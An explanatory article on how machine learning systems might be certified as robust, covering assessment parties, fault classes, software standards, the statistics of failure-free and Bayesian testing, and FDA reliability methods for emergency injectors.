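# Certifying machine learning robustness through statistical testing and third-party assessment

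## Certification, robustness and the failures that can only be sampled

Certification is a formal statement, made after an assessment, that a product meets stated requirements. Aircraft, cars and many medical devices need it before they go on sale, and certifiers have always had to vouch for more than they could test. For example, a replacement heart valve opens and closes about forty million times a year inside a patient, but a laboratory can run only a few valves for some months and must infer from those results how valves will perform in patients.

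Machine learning makes the inference harder. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down, and its inputs are often images, sounds or text. Even for small greyscale images, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has over 24,000 digits, so testers can only ever see a tiny fraction of them. Yet buyers and regulators would like an assessor to certify that such a system is robust, meaning that its performance stays acceptable when inputs or conditions vary. Medicine and transport have long experience of approving products on the evidence of samples. Whether that experience applies to machine learning depends on some distinctions that engineers drew well before neural networks became important in their work.

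### Who makes the statement

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, defines a first-party assessment as one done by the organisation that provides the product, a second-party assessment as one done by somebody with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and a third-party assessment as one done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant who acts for the maker and under its control still does first-party work. In this vocabulary, only a third party "certifies", while a maker "declares". Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the ISO/IEC wording, adds that neither kind of statement is in itself a legal guarantee. Everyday usage is looser, and "certification" in that wider sense covers all of the arrangements below.

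In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issues no approvals, as its *OVSC Mission* explains. Instead, since 1968 it has bought new vehicles from dealerships and sent them to contract laboratories for testing. If a vehicle appears to fail, NHTSA opens an investigation, which may lead to a recall.

Medical device regulation in the European Union is an example of third-party assessment. The rules are stricter for riskier devices, so heart valves face heavier regulation than sticking plasters. For some risk classes, the manufacturer must involve an independent "notified body" before it can put the CE mark on the device and sell it (European Commission, 2025). National authorities vet these bodies, and *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) bars them from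 ties to the manufacturer or to anyone else with an interest in the device.

In the United States, a public authority reviews the riskiest medical devices. Under FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* procedure, the maker of a life-sustaining device cannot sell it until the agency finds enough valid scientific evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. The same valve may therefore need a notified body's certificate in the European Union and FDA approval in the United States, based on much the same laboratory and clinical data.

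### Random faults and systematic faults

Safety engineers classify faults by their origin. A random hardware fault is a physical fault, such as a flipped bit in a memory chip, that arises by chance at a measurable rate. A systematic fault is a flaw in design, code or training that causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. The usual reference is IEC 61508, the parent standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Under its definitions, quoted by Schäbe (2025) in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, random failures result from hardware degradation, while systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause that only a change to the design, process or documentation can remove. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, objected that a bit flipped by stray photons is a random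 event but hardly "degradation".

A second chip protects against a random fault in the first, since both will rarely break at the same moment, but running a second copy of a faulty program does not help, because both copies fail on the same input.

A trained network's errors belong in the same class as software faults. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reasons that because IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, the faults of a medical learning system must be systematic too, and gives biased datasets and fragile models as examples. It notes, however, that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which covers the automotive standard derived from IEC 61508, places the faults peculiar to learning in the network's topology, the learning algorithm or the training set. These faults result in an incorrect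 output for some input, as with most software.

Some engineers resist this classification because learning involves chance. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a largely French group from aerospace, rail and car companies and research institutes, call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". That is true of training, where different random starting weights lead to different networks. But Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writing at NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that a network which has stopped learning is a fixed function. An image that it gets wrong today it will get wrong for ever. (Language models that draw their words at random put some of the chance back, on purpose.)

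How can a fixed function have a failure rate? Pai's answer is that the chance lies in the inputs. Let e(x) be 1 if the network's output for input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let Pr(x) be the probability that x turns up in use. Then

failure probability per input = Σ Pr(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses everyone behind an open umbrella and makes no other mistake. In a town where one pedestrian in 500 is behind an umbrella, its failure rate is 0.002 per pedestrian. In a desert town where one in 50,000 is, the rate is 0.00002, and nobody has touched a single weight. The rate describes the network and its surroundings together, which is why a certificate that leaves out the surroundings means very little.

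Nobody can calculate this sum directly. A programmer who suspects a bug can read the code and work out what triggers it, but nobody can do this with the weights of a large network. Mathematical proof helps in some cases. Delseny and colleagues discuss Reluplex, a tool that proves properties of neural networks without running through every case. But a proof needs a property in mathematical form, and no one has managed to write "this image contains a pedestrian" as a formula. Testers therefore have to sample inputs, check the outputs and count the failures.

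Khlaaf (2023) objects to this counting of failures, arguing in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that techniques built for random failures are infeasible for software and do nothing to uncover the design issues behind systematic ones. The second claim seems right, because a failure rate of 0.002 does not identify what causes the failures, and an assessor who stops at the number has learnt nothing about what to fix. The first claim is strongest against borrowing hardware methods wholesale, such as adding up the reliability of parts, and weaker against a failure rate whose randomness comes from the inputs. Schäbe, who writes only about hardware, takes an intermediate view that systematic failures do appear at random times, because the environment triggers them at random, but that engineers have never had a general way to assign probabilities to them.

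Pai's worked example is a learned component that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The safety analysis allows the component a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because the component looks at twelve successive images and needs to find the sign in only a certain number of them, the network may miss a sign in up to 12.4% of single images. Pai sets the test limit at 10%, and checking it takes at least 26,393 independent images by one cautious formula. The 12.4% figure assumes that misses are independent across the twelve images, but a network that misses a sign in one video frame will probably miss it in the next. If all the missed images belonged to the same tenth of the signs, the component would overlook one sign in ten, hundreds of times the allowed rate, and still pass the 10% limit. Pai recognises this and allows the independence assumption for setting requirements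 but not for verifying that a product meets them. A verifier would have to sample whole approaches to a sign, which are much scarcer than images.

### Three meanings of robustness

A system's application domain is the set of conditions and inputs for which it is approved. For automated vehicles, this is usually called the operational design domain and covers certain roads, speeds, weather and hours of the day. Khlaaf wants to extend the idea to AI systems in general, arguing that without a defined domain there are too many possible uses and risks to assess. The domain also determines what "robust" can mean, and the word has at least three meanings that require different evidence. For example, developers might train and approve a pedestrian detector for dry city streets in daylight.

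One meaning of robustness concerns random perturbation. A perturbation is a bounded change to an input, such as sensor noise, a little glare or a raindrop on the lens, that makes the picture slightly worse while the street and the person in it stay the same. If testers can specify how often each disturbance occurs and how strong it is, they can draw disturbances at random, apply them to test images and estimate how often the detector misses somebody. Delseny and colleagues define a closely related property, local robustness, as the extent to which similar inputs get equivalent responses.

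A shift in application domain changes Pr(x), even if no single image is noisy or odd. This happens when the manufacturer starts selling the same car in a country with snow, long dusks and pedestrians in hooded parkas. The failure rate measured on the old streets is weak evidence of the failure rate on the new ones, however many images were tested. The manufacturer can either test the car on a fresh sample from the new domain or limit where it may drive.

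Adversarial inputs are chosen to cause failure. For example, someone could print a pattern on a coat that makes a detector overlook the wearer. That pattern might not appear by chance in the lifetime of every car on the road, so random testing would correctly put its probability near zero. The estimate would still be useless against an attacker, who can print the pattern deliberately. The relevant questions are whether any input within the attacker's reach causes failure and how much effort it takes to find one. Schäbe makes the same point about hackers in general, arguing that the concept of probability fails against them.

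Makers of conventional airborne software treat a lack of robustness as a gap in the requirements. Pai proposes to do the same for networks by including abnormal and extreme inputs in the domain and its probabilities from the start. This is attractive for noise and snow, because one failure rate could then cover both ordinary errors and fragility. It does not help with the printed coat, because how often the coat appears depends on someone's intentions. Khlaaf would treat the coat as a matter of security, which protects a system from its environment, rather than safety, which protects the environment from the system. The division is sound engineering practice, but it does not make the pedestrian any safer, and a certificate that covers only chance disturbances should state that limit.

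### What certifiers of conventional software examine

Software certification mostly does not use failure rates. Pai notes that the guidelines for airborne software intentionally avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process, on the reasoning that few design errors should survive if a team works carefully enough and can show that it did. The main document is DO-178C. Engineers first assess how bad it would be if a function failed, then use the answer to assign an assurance level from E (no safety effect) to A (catastrophic). Higher levels require more evidence. The team writes requirements for the software, refines them until a programmer can code from them, reviews the code against them, and keeps records that trace each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it.

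At level A, the team must also meet a demanding coverage criterion, which *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) singles out in its review of the field. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. A condition that never makes a difference points to a mistake in the code or in the requirement.

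IEC 62304 plays a similar role for software in medical devices. Manufacturers assign software to class A if its failure could not cause injury, class B if it could cause non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. The class determines how much design documentation and verification the standard requires. The evidence is again mainly a record of how people worked, consisting of plans, requirements, architecture, tests, risk controls, and a procedure for handling problems after release.

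Much of this still applies when the software contains a neural network. The whole system still has written requirements, and reviewers can check the ordinary code that loads the weights and multiplies the matrices. But as Tambon and colleagues put it, programmers construct software deductively by writing down rules, whereas learning induces the rules from data. A requirement such as "detect children who are partly behind parked cars" therefore cannot be traced to particular weights, and a reviewer who reads the weights cannot judge whether any one of them is correct. Code coverage also becomes uninformative, because processing a single image executes nearly every line of the program that runs the network, yet testers learn almost nothing from it about how the network will handle the next image.

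The gap varies between kinds of machine learning. Delseny and colleagues note that a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of explicit questions, can be read from root to leaf after training and turned into detailed requirements in the conventional way. They also find a precedent for certifying a statistical method in the Kalman filters that aircraft use to estimate position from noisy measurements. Checking a filter's code cannot establish that its estimates are good enough, so aviation has a standard for that one function, DO-229, with detailed recommendations on the type and number of tests. But a Kalman filter has only a few inputs and a physical model of how its errors arise, while a neural network that processes camera images has many inputs and no such model.

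Aviation has been trying to fill the gap for some years. In August 2025, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish its guidelines for machine learning, ED-324, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the European aviation regulator, EASA, opened a consultation on its first AI proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act.

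When a record of good process is not enough, certification has to rely more on evidence of how the product behaves. A safety case can combine the two in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On European railways, an independent assessor already examines the system and its safety case before the authority will consider approval. For a learned pedestrian detector, a central claim in the safety case would have to be roughly that the detector misses fewer than a stated number of pedestrians per thousand on specified streets, in specified weather and under specified disturbances. The claim would also have to include that the method used to calculate this bound gives a correct bound 95 times in 100 when testers repeat the whole test, and that a body that neither built nor bought the detector vouches for the result.

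Each part of that claim can go wrong separately. The manufacturer may look at the data before choosing the acceptance limit, the number that the result has to meet. The test images may come from a sunnier city than the one where the car will drive, or the testers may count a thousand frames of one pedestrian as a thousand pedestrians. The assessor may also need next year's business from the company whose detector is under test.

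## How much testing without failure can show

The easiest bound of this kind to calculate comes from a test in which nothing fails. Suppose that the detector misses a proportion p of pedestrians, and that testers pick pedestrians independently and at random from the streets where the car will drive. The detector finds the first one with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p)², and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers decide how large a risk of a lucky pass they will accept, call it α, and choose n so that

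(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

If the detector gets through all n without a miss, they can state at confidence level 1 − α that its failure rate is below p, because a detector with a rate of p or more would pass such a test at most a fraction α of the time. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the number of passes needed is roughly

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p,

which comes to 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%.

To show with 99% confidence that a product's failure rate is at most one per 1,000 demands, a tester needs to observe about 4,600 demands without a failure. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. The number required is the same for a door latch and a neural network with a billion weights, and it does not depend on how many inputs are possible. The method is attractive for machine learning because the tester does not need to understand the weights.

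Testing becomes difficult when p is very small. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years at 25 miles per hour, day and night. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts when testing components, the distance would fall to 64 million miles, but a car exactly at the limit would pass half the time. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on those measures.

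Of course, the cars will have some. If the test plan allows one failure, the testers must add the probability of exactly one, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α.

A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7/p demands at 95% confidence and 6.6/p at 99%, where p is the failure probability to be ruled out. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence then takes about 6,600 demands instead of 4,600, and the claim about road deaths, at 95%, takes 435 million miles instead of 275 million. The plan has to include this allowance from the start. A tester who plans 4,600 demands, sees one failure and then extends the run to 6,600 gives the product a second chance to pass, which raises the probability of passing a product that fails once in 1,000 demands from 1% to about 1.6%.

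Estimating a rate takes even more testing than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and cause about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, which would take 100 cars 400 years. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would finish in 14 years. The arithmetic is fair, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has usually started selling them, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release them. Most robotaxi mileage also comes after release.

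### Very low failure rates

Littlewood (2000) notes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that aircraft flight control can require a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without failure, or about 525,000 years on one computer.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot avoid this. Like Pai, they treated the program as fixed and its inputs as random. A flight-control program reads its inputs at least ten times a second, so it reads them at least 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. If the program may fail on only one such flight in a billion, its failure rate per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testers running one copy of a program that just meets this target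 would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years on average, and they could rarely afford more than ten copies.

A reliability growth model uses debugging records to predict how reliable the latest version of a program will be. Programmers run the program until it fails, repair it and run it again, and the model fits a curve to this history. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen from 0.98 per input after one repair to 0.0008 after six. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the rates and extended it to the required level. If the trend continued to that level, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

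Littlewood explains that debugging slows down in this way because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and programmers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In records from nine IBM products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed independently once in 10,000 demands, they would fail together only once in 100 million. But experiments have shown that the versions do not fail independently, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everybody. Using several versions still gives some protection, but measuring how much would take the same impossible amount of testing. I expect two networks trained on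 the same images to fail even less independently than two programs by different teams.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 from the opposite direction, by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that, before the test, every failure rate λ per hour seems equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the weight on each λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

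t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. To be 99% confident that it will run through the next year, we would need to have seen it run for 99 years without failing.

These limits apply to what anyone can show before a product enters service, and engineers may well build better systems than they can demonstrate. Littlewood points out that civil aircraft have since earned safety records that match their makers' claims, but that equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

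### Nuclear protection software

Testing takes a manageable amount of time when a system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program handles one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, an expected 16 days of testing could show that it meets even the one-in-a-billion target. They did not think this helped with aircraft, whose computers cannot slow down.

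Failure-free testing does help with nuclear reactor protection software, which shuts a reactor down when its readings leave the safe range. The software waits for a demand, starts from a known state and responds within a short time, so each demand is close to an independent trial. The reliability requirements are also modest by aviation's standards. For the software at Sizewell B, a British power station, the original limit was one failure per 10,000 demands. Showing that the software meets this limit with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure.

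The station was licensed without such a test. According to Littlewood, the evidence at that stage came from the development process, an unusually large automated analysis of the code, and intensive testing that did not follow the statistics of real demands. The experts agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands but not one in 10,000. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety case found that one in 1,000 was enough, and engineers ran a statistical test on the larger scale only after licensing. The station also had a much simpler hard-wired system as a backup to the 100,000 lines of code.

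Computers have since made large tests practical for some software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on one processor core. At that speed, the 4.6 million tests needed to show a failure rate no higher than 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence take about four hours. Most of the time went on checking the answers against a formal specification that a computer could execute. The program itself could handle around a million cases a second.

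A pedestrian detector can also process images quickly, but there is no executable specification of a pedestrian to check its output against, so people have to label the images. Their labels have to be more reliable than the detector. If the labellers overlook half of the detector's misses at random, its true failure rate may be twice the calculated bound. If they consistently overlook one kind of miss, such as people reflected in shop windows, the bound does not cover that kind at all.

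### Products "proven in use"

Many products have already run for millions of hours before anyone asks for a certificate. In a "proven in use" argument, these hours count as a test. Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508 gives guidelines for such arguments, using the same mathematics. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a product needs 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence or 46 million at 99%.

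In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) report hearing from assessors that many developers simply want to enter their numbers and read off a result. They consider a client with logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, about twice what the stricter count demands, and argue that the claim still fails. The program's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened since it started, including the order and timing of events. One trial is therefore a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and hardly any run will occur twice. Some systems also carry data from one run into the next. The Linux kernel, for example, leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

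The count also assumes that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be "identical", not merely similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The maker's logs will usually omit this mode because it seems irrelevant to normal operation. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the new inputs otherwise match the past ones.

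This demanding standard seems stricter than necessary for modest targets. If old and new inputs differ in at most a fraction δ of cases, the failure rate can rise by at most δ. A mismatch on one input in 10,000 hardly matters when the target is one failure in 100, but it could make the true rate a thousand times too high when the target is one in 10 million. Nobody can measure δ for a camera filming streets, but an assessor can rule out claims that would require δ to be tiny.

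Software can also depend on conditions in its surroundings that are not ordinarily considered inputs. In one assessment, a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals and said it had tried to avoid any such dependence. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Testing with GPS available would not have revealed this problem, however long the software ran without failure.

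### Adding what the assessor already believes

The calculations so far leave out what an assessor knows before the test, such as how the team designed the product or how similar products have fared. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, then updates them to favour the rates that better explain the results. But few assessors can justify a whole probability distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the parts they made up can determine the conclusion.

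Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal ε. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method selects the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after the test, that the failure rate is below the limit p.

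When the test has no failures, the worst case puts all the probability at two points. The share θ goes to ε itself, the highest rate that the statement allows. The rest goes just above p, where a product is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing unnoticed. Bayes' theorem then gives a confidence of at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

"Confidence" here means the probability the assessor should assign to the claim after the test, not the confidence level of a repeated procedure.

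Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a car must drive without a death to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The answer depends on how sure the assessor is beforehand that the car meets the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

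The mileage this formula requires depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who gives the car about even odds of meeting the goal, a failure rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, needs roughly the same 275 million miles as RAND. One who begins 95% sure that the car meets the goal needs no miles, because that assessor is already at least 95% sure that it is as safe as human drivers. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below the goal, because the assessor specified no prior confidence in rates that low.

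A strong prior also helps little after a death. To show a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with the 90% prior needs 3.9 billion miles, while one who starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion. The 90% prior requires more miles because, after a death, the worst-case distribution that fits it is much more pessimistic.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that stops the car when the main system goes wrong. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods and look up how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be sound. That is sensible, but much of the evidence for safety would then concern the subsystem rather than the network. In an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019),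 Zhao, Robu and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars. For a third-party assessor, the method's main value may be that the maker has to state its prior openly, so that others can challenge it.

### Tests that may not be independent

Pai's taxiing aircraft showed that misses can cluster in successive images. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who suspects that failures cluster. Besides the failure rate, their model includes the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. The assessor states the probability that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that failures tend to come in bursts.

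As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises for a while and then, surprisingly, starts to fall. Even a very good system with a small failure rate becomes less likely to pass every test as their number grows. But if the tests are perfectly correlated, a million passes are no more surprising than one, and the system's failure rate may still be just above the limit. After enough passes, this explanation fits the record better than the explanation that the system is very good. In practice, the tests could be correlated because they were all easy, or because whatever judges the answers misses failures.

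Even a slight doubt that tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes the tests are independent can bound its failure rate at 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1.

Systems simple enough to have no faults are an exception. A perfect system passes every test, so a long run without failure never makes perfection a less plausible explanation. If an assessor thinks it 70% likely that a reactor's protection software is faultless, and 1% likely that the tests are positively correlated, the assessor's confidence would level off at about 98.6% as tests without failure accumulate. Nobody can reasonably claim perfection for a network that recognises pedestrians, and Salako and Zhao do not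 extend the exception to automated vehicles.

Since this is a worst-case calculation, a long run without failures is a reason to check the test itself, not necessarily a bad sign. An assessor can add known failures to the results to see whether the judge catches them, or test the system on inputs that are hard for other systems. A few isolated failures can even help, because they show that the tests can expose failures.

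In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) return to independent tests. They calculate the lowest probability, consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, that the system will handle its next m demands without failure, which is more practical to know than whether the failure rate is below a limit. The table gives the total number of demands needed for a 99% probability of handling the next 46 without failure. The first column of results is based on a prior in which all failure rates are equally likely. The second is based on only three probabilities from that prior (for a rate up to 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴) and the worst case for everything else.

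| Failures seen | All rates equally likely | Worst case given the three facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The columns differ because there were details that the assessor could not justify. If the assessor in this example had replaced 10⁻⁴ with anything above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, then after a single failure no number of further demands would have been enough to reach the 99% target. Salako and Muhammad leave open how best to turn varied evidence into such statements, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to write the method into a certification scheme.

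### Measuring margins instead of counting failures

All the methods above use pass/fail sampling, which records only whether each item failed. Margin sampling records how close each item came to failing and can require far fewer items. Makers of emergency injectors, for example, can use either.

Suppose a spring must deliver at least 10 newtons, and testers measure thirty springs and find an average of 15 newtons with a standard deviation of 1. From the thirty passes alone, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. But if the forces follow a normal distribution, the 10-newton minimum is five standard deviations below the average, and the best estimate of the failure rate is about 3 in 10 million. After allowing for uncertainty in the average and standard deviation, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 5 in 100,000. A pass/fail test would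 have to run nearly 60,000 springs without a failure to support the same bound.

All of this gain comes from the assumption about the distribution. Suppose that one spring in 1,000 left the furnace too early and delivers only 8 newtons. A sample of thirty will contain no such spring 97% of the time, and the measurements will look just as before, but the true failure rate is twenty times the bound. Checking that the thirty measurements fit a normal curve does not help much, because they come from the middle of the distribution and the failures are in its tail.

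Butler and Finelli extrapolated in a similar way when they extended a straight line through six repairs from failure rates near one in 1,000 down to a few in 10¹⁵. They assumed the line would hold only for the sake of argument, to show that the testing was impossible even then. An engineer testing springs may have physical reasons to trust the curve, and can inspect the furnace. A network's output scores also provide a margin, and RoMA, a method for testing neural networks, uses it. But the detector that misses everybody behind an umbrella is like the factory with the faulty furnace, because its scores for other pedestrians may be excellent and not reveal the problem.

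### What an update does to the evidence

Every count in this section applies to only one version of a product. Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the demands since the last repair, because a bad repair can do unlimited damage. An earlier, stricter proposal by Littlewood and David Wright still counts the failure and assumes that the repair changed nothing, which leads to the 9,229 demands in the table. Starting again from zero would always take fewer demands in total, since the failure must have come within the first 4,602.

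Growth models do not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues fitted several to 51 months of reports from the robotaxi company Waymo about human drivers taking over from its cars. The models were useful for planning tests but could not establish that the newest version was reliable. If the latest change had made the car much worse, the fitted curve would not have reflected it until the next failure.

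Discarding all the old evidence after a small update seems wasteful, so Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it an assessor could keep. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance required under the 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what A needed. B can need more miles than A because the assessor had a strong prior about A's safety but has only a doubtful comparison with A to support B. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

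A programmer can sometimes show that a change to conventional software affects only one function, but retraining a network can alter every weight. The new version may fail on images that the old one handled correctly, so 99% certainty that it is no worse would itself need strong evidence. A company that restarts its count with each update also limits what it can show. If it runs 100 cars day and night at 25 miles per hour and updates them every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. Driving that far without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 164 crashes per 100 million miles, slightly better than the 190 that American drivers report. The same fleet would need 150 months without an update to show that a version matches human drivers on deaths.

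## Medical devices: bench tests and clinical studies with numerical limits

An emergency injector holds a single dose of a drug such as adrenaline, so a person in anaphylactic shock, or a relative helping them, gets one chance to deliver it. Nobody can test that injector beforehand without using it up. *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020), from the American regulator FDA, recommends that makers design these products to inject successfully 99.999% of the time, a failure rate of one in 100,000, and show this at 95% confidence. FDA still listed the document as a draft in March 2026, and makers may propose other methods and targets.

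The target of one failure in 100,000 is a compromise between safety and supply. ISO 14971, a risk management standard, gives example bands for how often a harmful event happens. One failure in 10,000 counts as "probable", and in FDA's experience that rate probably leads to unacceptable numbers of injuries and to recalls. Rates below one in a million count as "improbable", but FDA feared that demanding them would cause drug shortages or delay new products. The target lies between these rates, and recent applications had shown that makers could reach it. FDA is stricter about the individual measurements behind the figure, such as the force needed to fire the injector. Their limits should be based on what matters clinically, regardless of what is convenient to manufacture.

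### Building a failure rate out of parts

Pass/fail sampling would take about 300,000 firings without a failure, according to the formula for failure-free tests, and each firing destroys an injector. The method FDA describes instead starts with a fault tree, which has the event to avoid, a failure to inject, at the top. Engineers list what could cause that failure (the cap sticks, the button is too stiff, the needle bends) and then what could cause each of those, until they reach "basic events" that they cannot divide further. Each basic event needs a probability supported by data.

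If any one of m basic events is enough to stop the injection, then

P(failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ.

With ten basic events and an equal share for each, none may happen more than once in a million injections. Counting failures would now take even more injectors than before, so the maker turns to margin sampling and measures forces, lengths and times. FDA recommends statistical tolerance intervals for this. A tolerance interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that covers at least a stated proportion of the whole production at a stated confidence level. For a measurement that follows a normal distribution and must stay below some limit, the upper end of the interval is

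x̄ + k·s,

where x̄ is the sample's average, s is its standard deviation, and k is a factor that depends on the sample size, the proportion and the confidence level.

Suppose that the button must take no more than 25 newtons to press, and that a sample averages 15 newtons with a standard deviation of 2. The limit is five standard deviations above the average. To claim at 95% confidence that 99.999% of buttons stay within the limit, the required number of standard deviations, k, is about 5.5 for a sample of 30 and 4.9 for a sample of 100. The same average and standard deviation therefore pass with 100 injectors but not with 30. If the button's share of the total is one in a million, 100 injectors are no longer enough and the maker needs roughly 600, which is still far fewer than 300,000.

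As with the 10-newton springs, testing fewer items is justified only if the measurements follow a normal curve. A tolerance interval that doesn't assume a particular curve needs as many items as counting does. FDA partly makes up for this by asking makers to link each basic event to controls in design or production. For example, the maker should check incoming parts and set a reject level that triggers an investigation, which gives inspectors another chance to find a weak batch.

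Independence matters when a failure requires several events together. Suppose an injector has two springs, either of which can drive the needle on its own, and each breaks once in 1,000 uses. If they break independently, both fail once in a million uses, but if they came from the same bad batch, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. FDA asks makers to look for such common causes and to consider whether they can justify assuming independence. The sum of probabilities above holds whether or not the events are independent. However, if ten bounds each hold at 95% confidence, their sum is not guaranteed to hold at 95%. Each bound would need to hold at 99.5% confidence to guarantee that in general.

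A new injector may also not represent one that has been carried in a handbag for a year. FDA therefore recommends "preconditioning" the samples, which means exposing them before the test to the conditions they are likely to meet before their expiry date, including shipping, vibration, drops, dust, low air pressure and extremes of temperature. Makers may speed up the ageing if they can show that the faster process wears out the injector in the same way as the slow one. This is robustness testing against a list of physical stresses, and engineers know enough about plastic, steel and rubber to write a reasonable list. The tests cover only the mechanism, and separate usability studies examine whether a panicking user holds the injector the right way round.

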